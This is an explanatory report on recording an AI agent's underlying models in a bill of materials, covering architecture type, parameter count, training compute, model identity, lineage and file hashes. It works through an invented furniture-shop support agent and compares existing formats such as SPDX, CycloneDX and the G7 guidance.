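# Documenting the model inside an AI agent: architecture type, parameter count and training compute in a bill of materials

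## What an AI agent is made of and what a bill of materials lists

An AI agent is a system in which a trained model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over several steps, towards a goal. A bill of materials is a structured list of a product's parts, usually in a form that programs can process. An agent's bill of materials lists the model, the software around it, and the tools and data that software can use. The entries for the model give its identity, its type of network, its number of parameters and the amount of computation used to train it. An auditor uses those entries to find out what the agent is running on and whether it needs closer scrutiny.

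It is often impossible to tell from the outside which model an agent uses. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents train other models, treats an agent as a scaffold (the software layer) plus an underlying model. Its tests pair the scaffold Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude models and Codex CLI with OpenAI's, but a third scaffold, OpenCode, accepts models from several providers. A company can swap the model under an OpenCode agent without changing the product's name, screens or tools. The agent may then need a different level of review if the new model is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time or, in some laws, one above a threshold of training compute.

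### A support agent, part by part

Suppose an online furniture shop runs a support agent, and a customer writes that her table arrived with a cracked leg. The scaffold combines her message with a system prompt, which holds the shop's standing instructions, and notes from her earlier contacts, then sends the whole text to the model. The model returns a line in an agreed format that names a tool, "order lookup", and an order number. The model cannot open the order database itself, so the scaffold reads the line, runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. On the second run, the model returns a search of the returns policy, and on the third, it returns a refund request for 80 euros. The scaffold checks that amount against a 100-euro cap in its own code, pays the refund and sends the model's closing message to the customer. Then it saves a note on the case.

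The shop's agent therefore consists of a model, a scaffold, some tools and a memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists six components: a foundation model, a planning module, memory, a tool layer, an interface to other agents, and the runtime that connects them. In the shop's agent, the planning module and the runtime are both part of the scaffold, and there are no other agents to interact with.

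The shop's bill of materials might look like this:

| Part | Component | Producer | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B with an adapter for support work | Alibaba (model), the shop (adapter) | Adapter 4 |
| Scaffold | Agent framework | An open-source project | 1.9 |
| Scaffold | System prompt | The shop | 31 |
| Scaffold | Abuse filter for incoming messages (a small trained classifier) | A software supplier | 2.2 |
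| Tools | Order lookup, refunds, policy search | The shop | 5.0 |
| Memory | Database of customer notes | The shop | 3.1 |

Each row can open into a further list. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners set the baseline for ordinary software, and CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) defines the document as "a nested inventory, a list of ingredients". For every component it asks for a producer, a name, a version, identifiers, a licence, the component's dependencies and a hash, which is a short code computed from a file that changes if anybody alters the file. It has no field for a parameter count or for training compute, and leaves additions for AI out of its scope. The shop's entry for its model goes further:

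| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name and producer | Qwen3-8B, Alibaba |
| Access | Open weights, running on the shop's own servers |
| Hash | Computed by the shop from the downloaded files |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Architecture type | Dense decoder-only transformer |
| Parameters | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 36 trillion |
| Training compute | About 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (estimate) |
| Training data | Unknown to the author of this list |
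| Adapter | LoRA, trained by the shop on 20 million tokens of past support conversations |

The shop and its adapter are invented, but the model is real. The figures for parameters, tokens and compute come from *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that tabulates them for a dozen small models. The word "unknown" in the data row follows a CISA rule that the author of the list must state whether they don't know a missing value or are withholding it. This matters to an auditor because only a withheld value is worth requesting from that author.

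### Reading the model's entry

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses a small, early model as an example, the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. At 32 bits each, its parameters fill about half a gigabyte of memory. Qwen3-8B has about 65 times as many parameters, which would fill 32 gigabytes at the same precision.

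Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The token figure in the shop's entry is the number of tokens Qwen3-8B processed in training, not the size of its vocabulary.

Architecture is the design of the network. Most leading models today are transformers, whose "attention" mechanism weighs how much each part of the input matters to the rest. "Decoder-only" means the model produces text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. "Dense" means the model uses its whole network for every token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which experiments on dense Qwen3 models, defines "dense" more precisely as having all parameters outside the embedding tables (which turn tokens into numbers) active for every token.

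Training happens in stages, which different companies may carry out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the usual order. In pre-training, developers run a vast and varied body of data through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model. They then refine it for use in post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones). The shop's adapter comes from a low-cost form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

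Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a teacher. The student's compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so a record that lists only the student can lead readers to underestimate the model.

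Compute is the field that newcomers most easily misread. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that fills a training run. Training compute is a total count of these. A chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The word "compute" itself is slippery too, since people also use it for the speed of a processor or for the hardware. *ÜberWeb* estimates the total with a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per training token:

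$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (36 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The factor of six covers the forward pass, which computes a prediction, and the backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports compute in petaFLOP-days. One petaFLOP-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ × 86,400. Training Qwen3-8B took about 20,000 petaFLOP-days. One such machine would have needed 55 years and a thousand would have needed 20 days, but the number of operations is the same. By the same rule, training the shop's adapter took roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the original training compute.

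The type of access listed in the table determines how much of the rest anyone can check. The shop can download an open-weight model's parameters, so it can count them, read the architecture from the accompanying files and compute the hash. If the shop had rented a model through a provider's interface (an API), it would have no files, so it would have to copy any values the provider had published and mark the hash as unknown, following CISA's rule.

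### From parts lists to agents

Manufacturers kept bills of materials before software companies did (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026, *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*). A software bill of materials (SBOM) lets a company find which of its products contain a component when someone discovers a flaw in it. The NTIA, a US agency, set out minimum fields for SBOMs in 2021, and CISA's list of July 2026 replaces them. Trained models and datasets did not fit well into SBOMs, so a working group at SPDX, one of the two widely used SBOM formats, started work on fields for them in 2021. The group considered 103 fields and kept 36, which appeared in SPDX 3.0 in April 2024. The G7 (2026) added optional guidance for AI this May. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, still find no broadly accepted minimum for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), and they argue that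 any AIBOM must come with a full SBOM, including the software that runs an agent. Proposals made specifically for agents date from this year, and none is a ratified standard. Chu proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials". *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) covers an agent's tools, permissions, memory and approval gates but leaves the model to a separate AIBOM, so an auditor who receives only the agent's list may still have to ask for the AIBOM.

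### Where the model ends

The shop's list puts the adapter with the model and the system prompt with the scaffold. Both change how the agent behaves, so separating them needs a reason. To find one, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and 43 of an AI model, and many of the model definitions depend on definitions of a system. They define a model narrowly, as trained parameters and their architecture. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these parts. Agents, with their tools and memory, are systems.

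In practice, the definition covers anything that is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. The downloaded weights of Qwen3-8B meet both conditions. The system prompt does not consist of trained parameters, however strongly it steers the output, and neither does the database of customer notes. The customer's message is data passing through the system, not a component of it. The "temperature" setting, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, contains no trained parameters.

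The LoRA adapter can be listed with its base model rather than as a separate model. Sun and colleagues treat several trained parts as one model when they produce a single inference together and cannot do so alone, and the adapter does not work without its base. The abuse filter has trained parameters and produces its output without Qwen3-8B, so by the same reasoning it is a second, small model. The shop listed it under "scaffold", where an auditor who reads only the model row would miss it.

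Architecture is an awkward fit because it isn't trained. Sun and colleagues include it because parameters cannot be used to compute anything without a specification of how to apply them. By architecture they mean that full specification, including every connection and operation. The architecture field in the shop's entry gives only a family name, "dense decoder-only transformer", which describes too many models to identify one.

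Other bodies distinguish the model from the system differently. The OECD's definitions, on which most regulatory ones are based, have changed over the years, and a 2022 diagram puts the "AI model" where an earlier one had the system's whole operational logic. The narrow definition is easier to use in an inventory because someone with access to the files can identify everything it covers. It is harder to apply to commercial products because, as Sun and colleagues note, providers often bundle a bare model with other components. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A customer who enters a product's name in the model row may therefore be describing a system.

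A Chinese court found the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, guilty of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them and not with the underlying model, because components they had added around the model had led it to produce the obscene text. Even a complete and accurate entry for the model in a bill of materials would not have shown the problem.

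## What existing formats ask about the model

The furniture shop chose its own fields for Qwen3-8B, but it could have taken most of them from published formats. These formats identify a model in largely the same way but differ in how they describe its size. None of the five formats compared below has a dedicated field for training compute.

The G7's cybersecurity agencies published their minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI" on 12 May 2026. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency's page for the text, presents them as guidance on what people can reasonably expect such a list to contain. The elements are a checklist and don't define a file syntax. The two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, do define one. SPDX 3.0.1 (2024) includes an "AI profile", a group of fields for models and AI applications. CycloneDX 1.7, from the software-security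 foundation OWASP, has a "model card", a structured description of a model inside the bill of materials. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* describes AgBOM, an inventory for agents, as an extension of existing formats. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents AIRS, a security-scanning scheme from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

| Format | Identity | Architecture | Parameter count | Training compute | Energy | What it requires |
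|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Name, identifiers, version, producer, hash | An example under "Model properties" | An example under "Model properties" | None | None | Nothing (voluntary guidance) |
| SPDX 3.0.1, AI profile | Name, version, supplier, download location | No dedicated field; free text for "type of model" | None | None | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Basic identity and licence; no AI-specific field |
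| CycloneDX 1.7, model card | Name, version, supplier, hashes | Architecture family and specific architecture | None | None | By activity, including training | Component type and name |
| OWASP, AgBOM | Name, version, endpoint | None | None | None | None | No levels given |
| Nathanson and colleagues, AIRS | Name, ID, version, hash of every file | No name for the type; a check of the network's dimensions | None | None | None | 8 of 41 fields |

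### Identity

Seven of the thirteen elements in the G7's "Models cluster" identify the model: its name, identifiers, version, timestamp, producer, hash value and hash algorithm. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group allows more than one producer, such as the companies that pre-trained, post-trained or fine-tuned the model, so the shop could name both Alibaba and itself. Lineage belongs in another element, the model description, where a developer can name the earlier model that it fine-tuned or distilled.

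SPDX is stricter. Its AI profile requires a name, version, supplier, release time, download location and primary purpose. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* also require the author to record two licences, the one the producer declared and the one the author concluded was correct. The download location is awkward for a model rented through an API, because the customer has nothing to download. Required fields are also easy to miss. The "minimal example" on the SPDX AI Working Group's website omits the supplier and release time.

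AgBOM suits rented models better. Its model entry records the name, version, description, endpoint, context window and arguments. The endpoint is the address the agent sends its requests to, and the arguments are settings passed to the model. OWASP also wants the list to change whenever somebody adds a model, removes one or changes what it can do. The list would then show the kind of model swap a company can make under an OpenCode agent, if the software producing the list detects it. The design is unfinished. The CycloneDX version is a working draft, and OWASP marks the SPDX version "help wanted".

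Chu's "Agent Bill of Materials" (ABOM), from April 2026, has fields for the model's ID, version and hash. It comes with a JSON Schema, which sets the rules for the data's layout, and a program that checks an ABOM against those rules.

A short entry like AgBOM's or ABOM's can be enough for a well-known model, since an auditor with the exact name and version can look up the rest. It's much less useful for a model that a company has fine-tuned and renamed, because there may be nothing to look up.

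### Architecture and parameter count

The G7 text puts architecture and parameter count under "Model properties", an element that can hold any number of more detailed entries. Its examples for architecture include decoder-only and encoder-decoder designs, transformers, and named families such as the Generative Pre-trained Transformer. Another example, "the number of parameters/model size", is ambiguous because model size can also mean file size. Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters, but its files take up 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Two companies could enter different figures for the same model without either making a mistake.

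Smurf, an earlier schema from the AIRS team, avoided this by using separate fields for "Parameter Count", the total number of model parameters, and "Model Size", the storage footprint. Nathanson and colleagues tried the schema on their laboratory's internal AI platform and filled it in for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that the developer had not published or that outsiders could not verify. The team concluded that documentation should concentrate on what people can check, and built AIRS around automated scans of a model's files.

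AIRS doesn't include a parameter count, although the count would have passed that test for any open-weight model. One AIRS check compares a model's configuration with the dimensions of its weights, and multiplying out those dimensions gives the number of parameters. The team more likely left the count out because they designed AIRS to find tampering and unsafe files, and a model's size is little help in detecting either.

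CycloneDX has the best fields for architecture, with one for the family, such as "transformer", and another for the specific design. Both are in the model card's "modelParameters" section, which has no field for the number of parameters. According to the documentation of SBoM, a software library for writing bills of materials, CycloneDX derived the model card from Google's TensorFlow Model Card Toolkit.

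CycloneDX also publishes a list of official names for optional extra properties, including `cdx:ai-ml:model:parameter`. Its description refers to learned parameters that the model's architecture dictates before training. The architecture fixes how many learned parameters there are, but training sets their values, so it isn't clear whether the field should hold the number or the values. One author might enter the total number of parameters and another the width of a layer.

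The SPDX AI profile records less about the model than the SPDX AI Working Group's description suggests. The group lists "model architecture and parameters" among the things the profile documents, but *typeOfModel* is a free-text field whose examples are ways of learning (supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning). A developer could write "dense decoder-only transformer" there, but a program searching thousands of records could not rely on finding an architecture in that field. The *hyperparameter* field takes pairs of names and values for settings chosen before training, and its definition explicitly separates these from learned parameters. The number of layers is one of its examples. A developer could list every dimension of the network there, but the reader would have to calculate the parameter count from them.

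### Training compute and energy

The examples for the G7's "Model training properties" element are training techniques, including supervised and self-supervised learning, fine-tuning stages and several kinds of reinforcement learning. The examples for SPDX's free-text *informationAboutTraining* field cover data, algorithms, training techniques and evaluation metrics. An author could add a FLOP count to either field, but neither set of examples includes one, so an author who followed them exactly would leave it out.

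Energy is the nearest thing to compute that any of these formats records. SPDX has separate fields for the energy used in training, fine-tuning and inference, each with a quantity and a unit. CycloneDX records energy in kilowatt-hours for each activity, including training. SPDX also lets authors estimate energy from the number of floating-point operations if they have no direct measurement, but they then record only the energy estimate and not the operation count, which is the number an auditor wants.

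The conversion depends on the hardware. Suppose Alibaba had trained Qwen3-8B on chips that each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and drew 700 watts. Dividing the total compute by the speed gives the number of chip-seconds, and multiplying by the power gives the energy:

$$\frac{1.7 \times 10^{24}}{4 \times 10^{14}} \times 700 \approx 3.0 \times 10^{12}\ \text{joules} \approx 830{,}000\ \text{kWh}$$

Chips that did half as much work per joule would have used about 1.7 million kilowatt-hours for the same training run. An auditor who sees only the energy figure could therefore misjudge the compute by a factor of two, or more if the figure includes cooling. Mistakes in units or decimal points could also mislead the auditor. SPDX's own explanation of its energy fields gives 0.0042 kilowatt-hours the value 0.042.

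The next version of SPDX, 3.1, may change some of these fields. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for testing in January and warned that features could still change. According to Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026), this candidate updates the AI profile, and plans for the second include the security of AI agents. SPDX's *News & Announcements* listed no final release by mid-October, so 3.0.1 remains the stable version.

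### A complete record

The record below combines fields from these formats, none of which has them all. It describes the shop's model, and the details of the shop's own files, settings and dates are invented. The identity fields come mainly from the G7 list, the context window from AgBOM and the G7 list, and the energy field from SPDX and CycloneDX. The separate parameter count follows Smurf. This report adds the training compute field.

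Each value has a unit where it needs one, and a scope, which is the part of the model or stage of training it covers. The source, date and status columns develop a proposal by Nathanson and colleagues, who suggest attaching a source, a level of confidence and notes to every answer, along with the date. The status can take four values:

- **Measured:** the author of the record obtained the value from the files or the running system.
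- **Declared:** a producer stated it.
- **Estimated:** somebody calculated it from other values.
- **Undisclosed:** the producer has not published it.

| Field | Value and unit | Scope | Source | Date (2026) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Qwen3-8B | Base model | Alibaba's download page | 2 September | Declared |
| Producers | Alibaba; the shop | Base model; adapter | Download page; shop's training log | 2 September | Declared |
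| Version | Commit ID, in an attached file list | Downloaded files | Download log | 2 September | Measured |
| Hashes | SHA-256, one per file, in the same list | Base model and adapter | Shop's calculation | 2 September | Measured |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Base model | Licence file | 2 September | Declared |
| Access | Open weights on the shop's own server | Model in use | Server settings | 14 September | Measured |
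| Context window | 32,768 tokens | Limit set by the shop | Server settings | 14 September | Measured |
| Lineage | Qwen3-8B, then adapter 4 | The shop's fine-tuning only | Shop's training log | 14 September | Declared |
| Architecture type | Dense decoder-only transformer | Base model | Configuration file | 2 September | Measured |
| Total parameters | 8 billion | Base model, including embedding tables | Count from the weight files | 2 September | Measured |
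| Active parameters | All those outside the embedding tables | Each token | Configuration file | 2 September | Measured |
| Adapter parameters | 44 million | Adapter 4 | Count from the adapter file | 14 September | Measured |
| Training tokens | 36 trillion | Base model | *ÜberWeb* | 3 September | Declared |
| Training compute | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Base model; excludes the training of any teacher model | 6 × parameters × tokens | 3 September | Estimated |
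| Adapter compute | About 10¹⁸ FLOP | Adapter 4 | Same rule, with the shop's token count | 14 September | Estimated |
| Training energy | No value (kWh) | Base model | Search of Alibaba's documents | 3 September | Undisclosed |
| Training data | No full list of sources | Base model | Search of Alibaba's documents | 3 September | Undisclosed |

The status column matters most where one value depends on another. The shop calculated training compute from a parameter count it had measured and a token count it had not verified. It got the token count second-hand from *ÜberWeb*, so an auditor who doubts the estimate should start with what Alibaba published about tokens. If the true token count were half the recorded one, the training compute would also be half the estimate.

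CISA's "unknown" means only that whoever wrote the list doesn't have the information, while "undisclosed" also gives the reason it is missing. The shop can't provide the training data because Alibaba hasn't published it, so an auditor who wants it would need to ask Alibaba.

If the shop rented a model through an API, it would enter the provider's address under "access" and mark most of the measured rows as declared or undisclosed instead.

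### Putting the record into an existing file

The shop doesn't need a new file format for this. CycloneDX accepts extra properties, each consisting of a name and a value, and the shop can attach them to the component that describes the model. The entry for training compute might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "Qwen3-8B",
  "properties": [
    {"name": "shop:compute:base:value", "value": "1.7e24"},
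    {"name": "shop:compute:base:unit", "value": "FLOP"},
    {"name": "shop:compute:base:scope",
     "value": "base model; excludes teacher models"},
    {"name": "shop:compute:base:source",
     "value": "6 x parameters x tokens"},
    {"name": "shop:compute:base:date", "value": "2026-09-03"},
    {"name": "shop:compute:base:status", "value": "estimated"}
  ]
}
```

The names are long because the record has two compute figures, one for the base model and one for the adapter. If the shop called both units "unit", a program couldn't match each unit to its number. The six parts share the prefix `shop:compute:base`, which keeps them together.

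The same pairs fit into SPDX 3.0.1 through an extension called `CdxPropertiesExtension`, which is designed to be compatible with CycloneDX's properties. It stores each pair as a `cdxPropName` and a `cdxPropValue`, and an author attaches it to the package that describes the model. Values are plain text, so SPDX will accept "1.7e24", "1.7 septillion" or any other text in the compute field. The shop's own software has to check that the value is a number.

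Custom properties also have no agreed meaning outside the company that invented them. Another retailer might call the same field `training_flops`, and a regulator comparing the two records would need a table to translate between them. SPDX extensions are partly a way to find out what the standard lacks. Users add a missing field as an extension, try it out and then submit it for a later version. If several companies used the same names for compute, they would have a reasonable case for making it a standard field.

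Nathanson and colleagues recommend exporting to SPDX rather than CycloneDX in the near term, because in their October 2025 comparison they found little in CycloneDX 1.6 that matched AIRS. They understate what CycloneDX covers. They found no place in it for evaluation metrics, although its model card has a section for quantitative analysis. They also found no place in SPDX for a list of file hashes, although SPDX has a field for verifying the integrity of any package or file. Either format will do for the record described above, but CycloneDX is slightly more convenient because it already has architecture fields.

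### Can anyone measure these things?

Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs from August 2021 to July 2025, has doubts about the G7 list. He told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, that he "liked a lot" of its seven clusters but found many of them "hard to measure or even hard to define in a specific, cross-organization fashion". The objection is serious because a bill of materials is only useful if a value means the same thing to the company that writes it and the company that reads it.

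Fields about the model are much less ambiguous when every number has a unit and a scope. Different organizations will read "8 billion parameters, including embedding tables" the same way, but "model size: 8" leaves them to guess what was counted. OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI*, still at version 0.1.0, starts on this work by turning the G7 elements into a machine-readable vocabulary, though two organizations can use the same name for an element and still count different things.

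A precise definition can also leave out what the reader needs to know. The G7 group considered including an AI system's level of autonomy, which it thought might become more relevant with agents, but decided against making it a separate element. SPDX has such a field, with the values "yes" for a fully automated system, "no" if a human takes part in any of its decisions, and a third for no assertion. If the furniture shop's staff approved refunds above the 100-euro cap, the correct value for its agent would be "no", the same as for an agent that needed approval for every action.

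The shop can count the parameters of an open-weight model itself. Pitloom, a tool that SPDX announced in October 2026, automates some of this work by extracting metadata directly from several common types of model file. Nobody can read the training compute from those files, because weights contain no record of how many operations produced them. Nathanson and colleagues suggest separate questions for developers, who control training, and deployers, who run the model. In the shop's record, Alibaba would then be responsible for the training tokens and compute, and the shop for the adapter, the context window and the hashes of the files it runs.

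This division addresses Friedman's point only if the developer responds. A developer may regard its training compute as a trade secret, and the G7 elements are voluntary, so it need not disclose the figure. The "undisclosed" status at least keeps a missing value from looking like an oversight. But an auditor checking whether an agent runs on a frontier model would then have to identify the model and estimate its compute from other evidence.

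## Identifying the model or models behind an agent

Nobody can check an agent's parameter count or training compute without knowing exactly which model the figures belong to. If the furniture shop had entered its model as "Qwen", an auditor could not have checked the listed count of 8 billion parameters, because Alibaba has released models of many sizes under that name. A wrong name is more dangerous than a vague one, because an auditor who finds that the figures match the name will approve a record of a model the agent doesn't use.

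### The models behind 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. One of its 45 fields records the model's name, its checkpoint (one saved version of the weights) where available, and whether users can choose the model.

Nearly all of the 30 agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only those three companies and Chinese developers use their own models. Other developers depend on a supplier that can raise its prices, suffer an outage or release a less safe version. Staufer and colleagues also see an advantage in this concentration, since evaluators can focus on a few models. But an auditor has to know which version an agent runs on to use those evaluations.

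The study doesn't count how many agents name an exact version, and the entries vary widely. Claude Code's entry is "any Claude model", with a default that depends on the customer's subscription. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page lists several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Instant, and notes that the choice varies as OpenAI retires older ones. For Perplexity's browser agent, the index's *Comet* page lists only "unsure", which the annotators used when the information might exist somewhere.

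The entry for Salesforce's Agentforce in the AI Agent Index names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as suppliers. Salesforce's *Agentforce supply chain notices and license information* (2026) also includes terms for Meta's Llama 4, but it refers to OpenAI's products only as "OpenAI generative AI models". That is precise enough for a notice about usage policies, but a customer filling in a bill of materials would have to ask Salesforce for the model versions.

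The researchers used public documents and developers' replies and did not test the products. Only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments. The AI Agent Index covers large, general-purpose agents and leaves out specialised ones like the shop's, so the dominance of three model families may not extend to small companies that download open weights. Its home page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest in June 2026.

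### Dated versions and aliases

Suppose the shop finds that Qwen3-8B handles angry customers badly, so it rents a larger model for difficult complaints. The provider (invented for this example) sells this model under two names. `large-2026-06-10` is a dated version that the provider promises not to change, while `large-latest` is an alias that the provider can point to a different model at any time.

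The alias saves the shop work because its agent gets each new model without a code change. But a correct bill of materials can suddenly become wrong even though nobody at the shop has changed anything. The new model may have a different architecture, ten times the training compute and a safety evaluation that nobody at the shop has read.

The shop should record the alias its scaffold requests, the dated version the alias pointed to and when it checked. Many APIs return a model name with every response, and the scaffold can save it. If the API returns only the alias, the shop should mark the dated version as undisclosed.

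Dated versions are safer, but when the provider retires one, the shop has to move to another model, possibly in a hurry. Open-weight models have the same two kinds of name. The name "Qwen3-8B" on a download page works like an alias, since the page's owner can replace the files, while the commit ID in the shop's record identifies one fixed set of files.

The record should also name the host, because the company that developed a model isn't always the one running it. Salesforce's notice, for example, refers to "Anthropic on AWS", where AWS is Amazon's cloud service. Two hosts can offer a model under the same name but run it at different numerical precision or with different software.

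### One entry for each model

After its upgrade, the shop's agent uses seven models:

| Role | Model | Identity in the record | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse filter | Small classifier | Version 2.2, file hash | Every incoming message |
| Router | Small classifier | Version 1.0, file hash | Every message that passes the filter |
| Main model | Qwen3-8B with adapter 4 | Commit ID, file hashes | Routine messages |
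| Complaints model | Large rented model | `large-latest`; `large-2026-06-10` when checked on 1 October | Messages the router marks as difficult |
| Fallback | Medium rented model | `medium-2025-11-04` | When the complaints model fails to answer |
| Sub-agent for assembly manuals | A manufacturer's model | Undisclosed | Questions about parts |
| Drafting model | Chosen by staff | Default and full list of permitted models | When staff write a reply themselves |

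A single "model" row for this agent would probably name Qwen3-8B, which handles the most messages. The router might send only 5% of messages to the large model, but those are the disputes over money, and the large model is also the most likely to count as a frontier model. Without each model's role, an auditor could not tell which one handles these disputes. The router needs an entry too, because a new version can change which model handles a complaint even if the other models stay the same.

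Some companies can't see how their supplier routes requests. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, automatically selects a model from OpenAI's range. A company using Breeze could record the range and note that HubSpot's software makes the choice, but it could not truthfully name one model.

The fallback is easy to forget because it rarely runs. If the large model is available 99.5% of the time, the fallback covers the remaining 44 hours a year. An auditor who tests the agent on an ordinary day will not encounter it, and the shop may not have tested it since adding it.

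The manufacturer's sub-agent is a whole agent with its own scaffold and tools, so it should come with its own bill of materials, which the shop can attach to the one it keeps. If the manufacturer won't provide one, the shop should keep the row and mark the model as undisclosed, because deleting the row would make the agent look simpler than it is.

Nine of the 30 agents in the Index explicitly let users choose among models from different providers. To find out whether one of these agents can run on a frontier model, an auditor should check the list of permitted models before the default, because an organization might set a small model as the default and still let any employee switch to the most powerful one on sale.

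Even a complete list shows only which models could have run. To find out which one refused a particular refund, an auditor needs a log. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose connecting the list and the log in a graph called "Agent-BOM", which is separate from OWASP's AgBOM and Chu's ABOM. One layer of the graph holds models, prompts, tools and long-term memory, and another holds the goals, reasoning and actions of a particular run. Links between the layers let an auditor trace an action backwards.

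Li and colleagues compared existing methods on six questions that auditors ask after an incident. By their assessment, ordinary and AI bills of materials partly help find where a risk entered the system but don't help with the other five questions. The comparison is not neutral, because they wrote the questions and gave their own design full marks on all six. They also tested the design on only four attack scenarios, in an agent environment called OpenClaw. But the gap they describe is real, and the shop can easily close part of it by saving the exact model name beside every action in its log.

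### Recording lineage

Since a fine-tuned model may carry a new name, its record should list each parent with an exact version, and explain the relationship:

| Relationship | What to record | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter on a base model | Both names, versions and sets of hashes | Both sets of files |
| Fully fine-tuned model | The base, the new files and who did the training | Similarity between the two sets of weights |
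| Merge of several models | Every parent, its share and the merging method | Whether the recipe reproduces the merged weights |
| Compressed copy | The original, the new precision and the conversion software | Whether repeating the conversion gives the same files |
| Student of a teacher model | The teacher's exact version, the kind of output used and the number of examples | Usually only the developer's own documents |

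The shop keeps its adapter in a separate file, so the hashes of Qwen3-8B still match the original download. It could instead build the adapter into the base. For each weight matrix $W$ that LoRA modifies, the adapter consists of two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, and their product gives the change:

$$W' = W + BA$$

(This leaves out a scaling factor.) If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain about 131,000. $W'$ is the same size as $W$, so the combined model has the same parameter count as Qwen3-8B. Its hashes are entirely different, however, so a program comparing hashes would treat the two models as unrelated.

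An auditor with both sets of files can still find the connection by subtracting $W$ from $W'$. Apart from rounding errors, every row of the difference is a combination of the same 16 rows. Two models trained separately would almost never differ in this way. The test is weaker if somebody has continued training all the weights, and it fails if the auditor doesn't know which base model to try.

Merging combines the weights of models that share an architecture, for example by adding 60% of each weight in one model to 40% of the matching weight in another. The merged model has the same number of parameters as each original, so the parameter count doesn't show that a merge took place. If a record names only one of the original models, readers won't learn the other's licence or any known flaws.

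Distillation is the hardest relationship to verify, because the student may share no weights with its teacher. If the shop trained a small model on answers from its rented one, it could use its own logs to list the teacher and the number of examples. For Qwen3-8B, it has to rely on Alibaba for this information. CycloneDX has a "pedigree" section for a component's ancestors, but a teacher isn't an ancestor in the usual sense, so the shop should label the relationship explicitly. It should do the same for any model the teacher was distilled from, and note where the known lineage ends.

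### Checking downloaded files

The standard check for open weights is a SHA-256 hash, a 64-character code computed from the file. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

The shop hashes every file after the download and compares the results with the hashes on the publisher's page. It then hashes the copies on the server that runs the agent. The list should also include the configuration and tokenizer files, because altering them can change the agent's behaviour without changing any weights.

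If the codes match, the files are identical. If they don't, the shop can't tell from the codes how much has changed. A harmless copy in another file format fails the comparison just as a tampered model does, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering.

A correct file on the disk doesn't guarantee that the server loaded it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes software that addresses this by capturing the model's state before loading, during the run and afterwards. The software extracts the architecture, parameter count and file checksum, then hashes the outputs. A Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, ties those outputs to the bill of materials, so altering a result later would change the combined hash.

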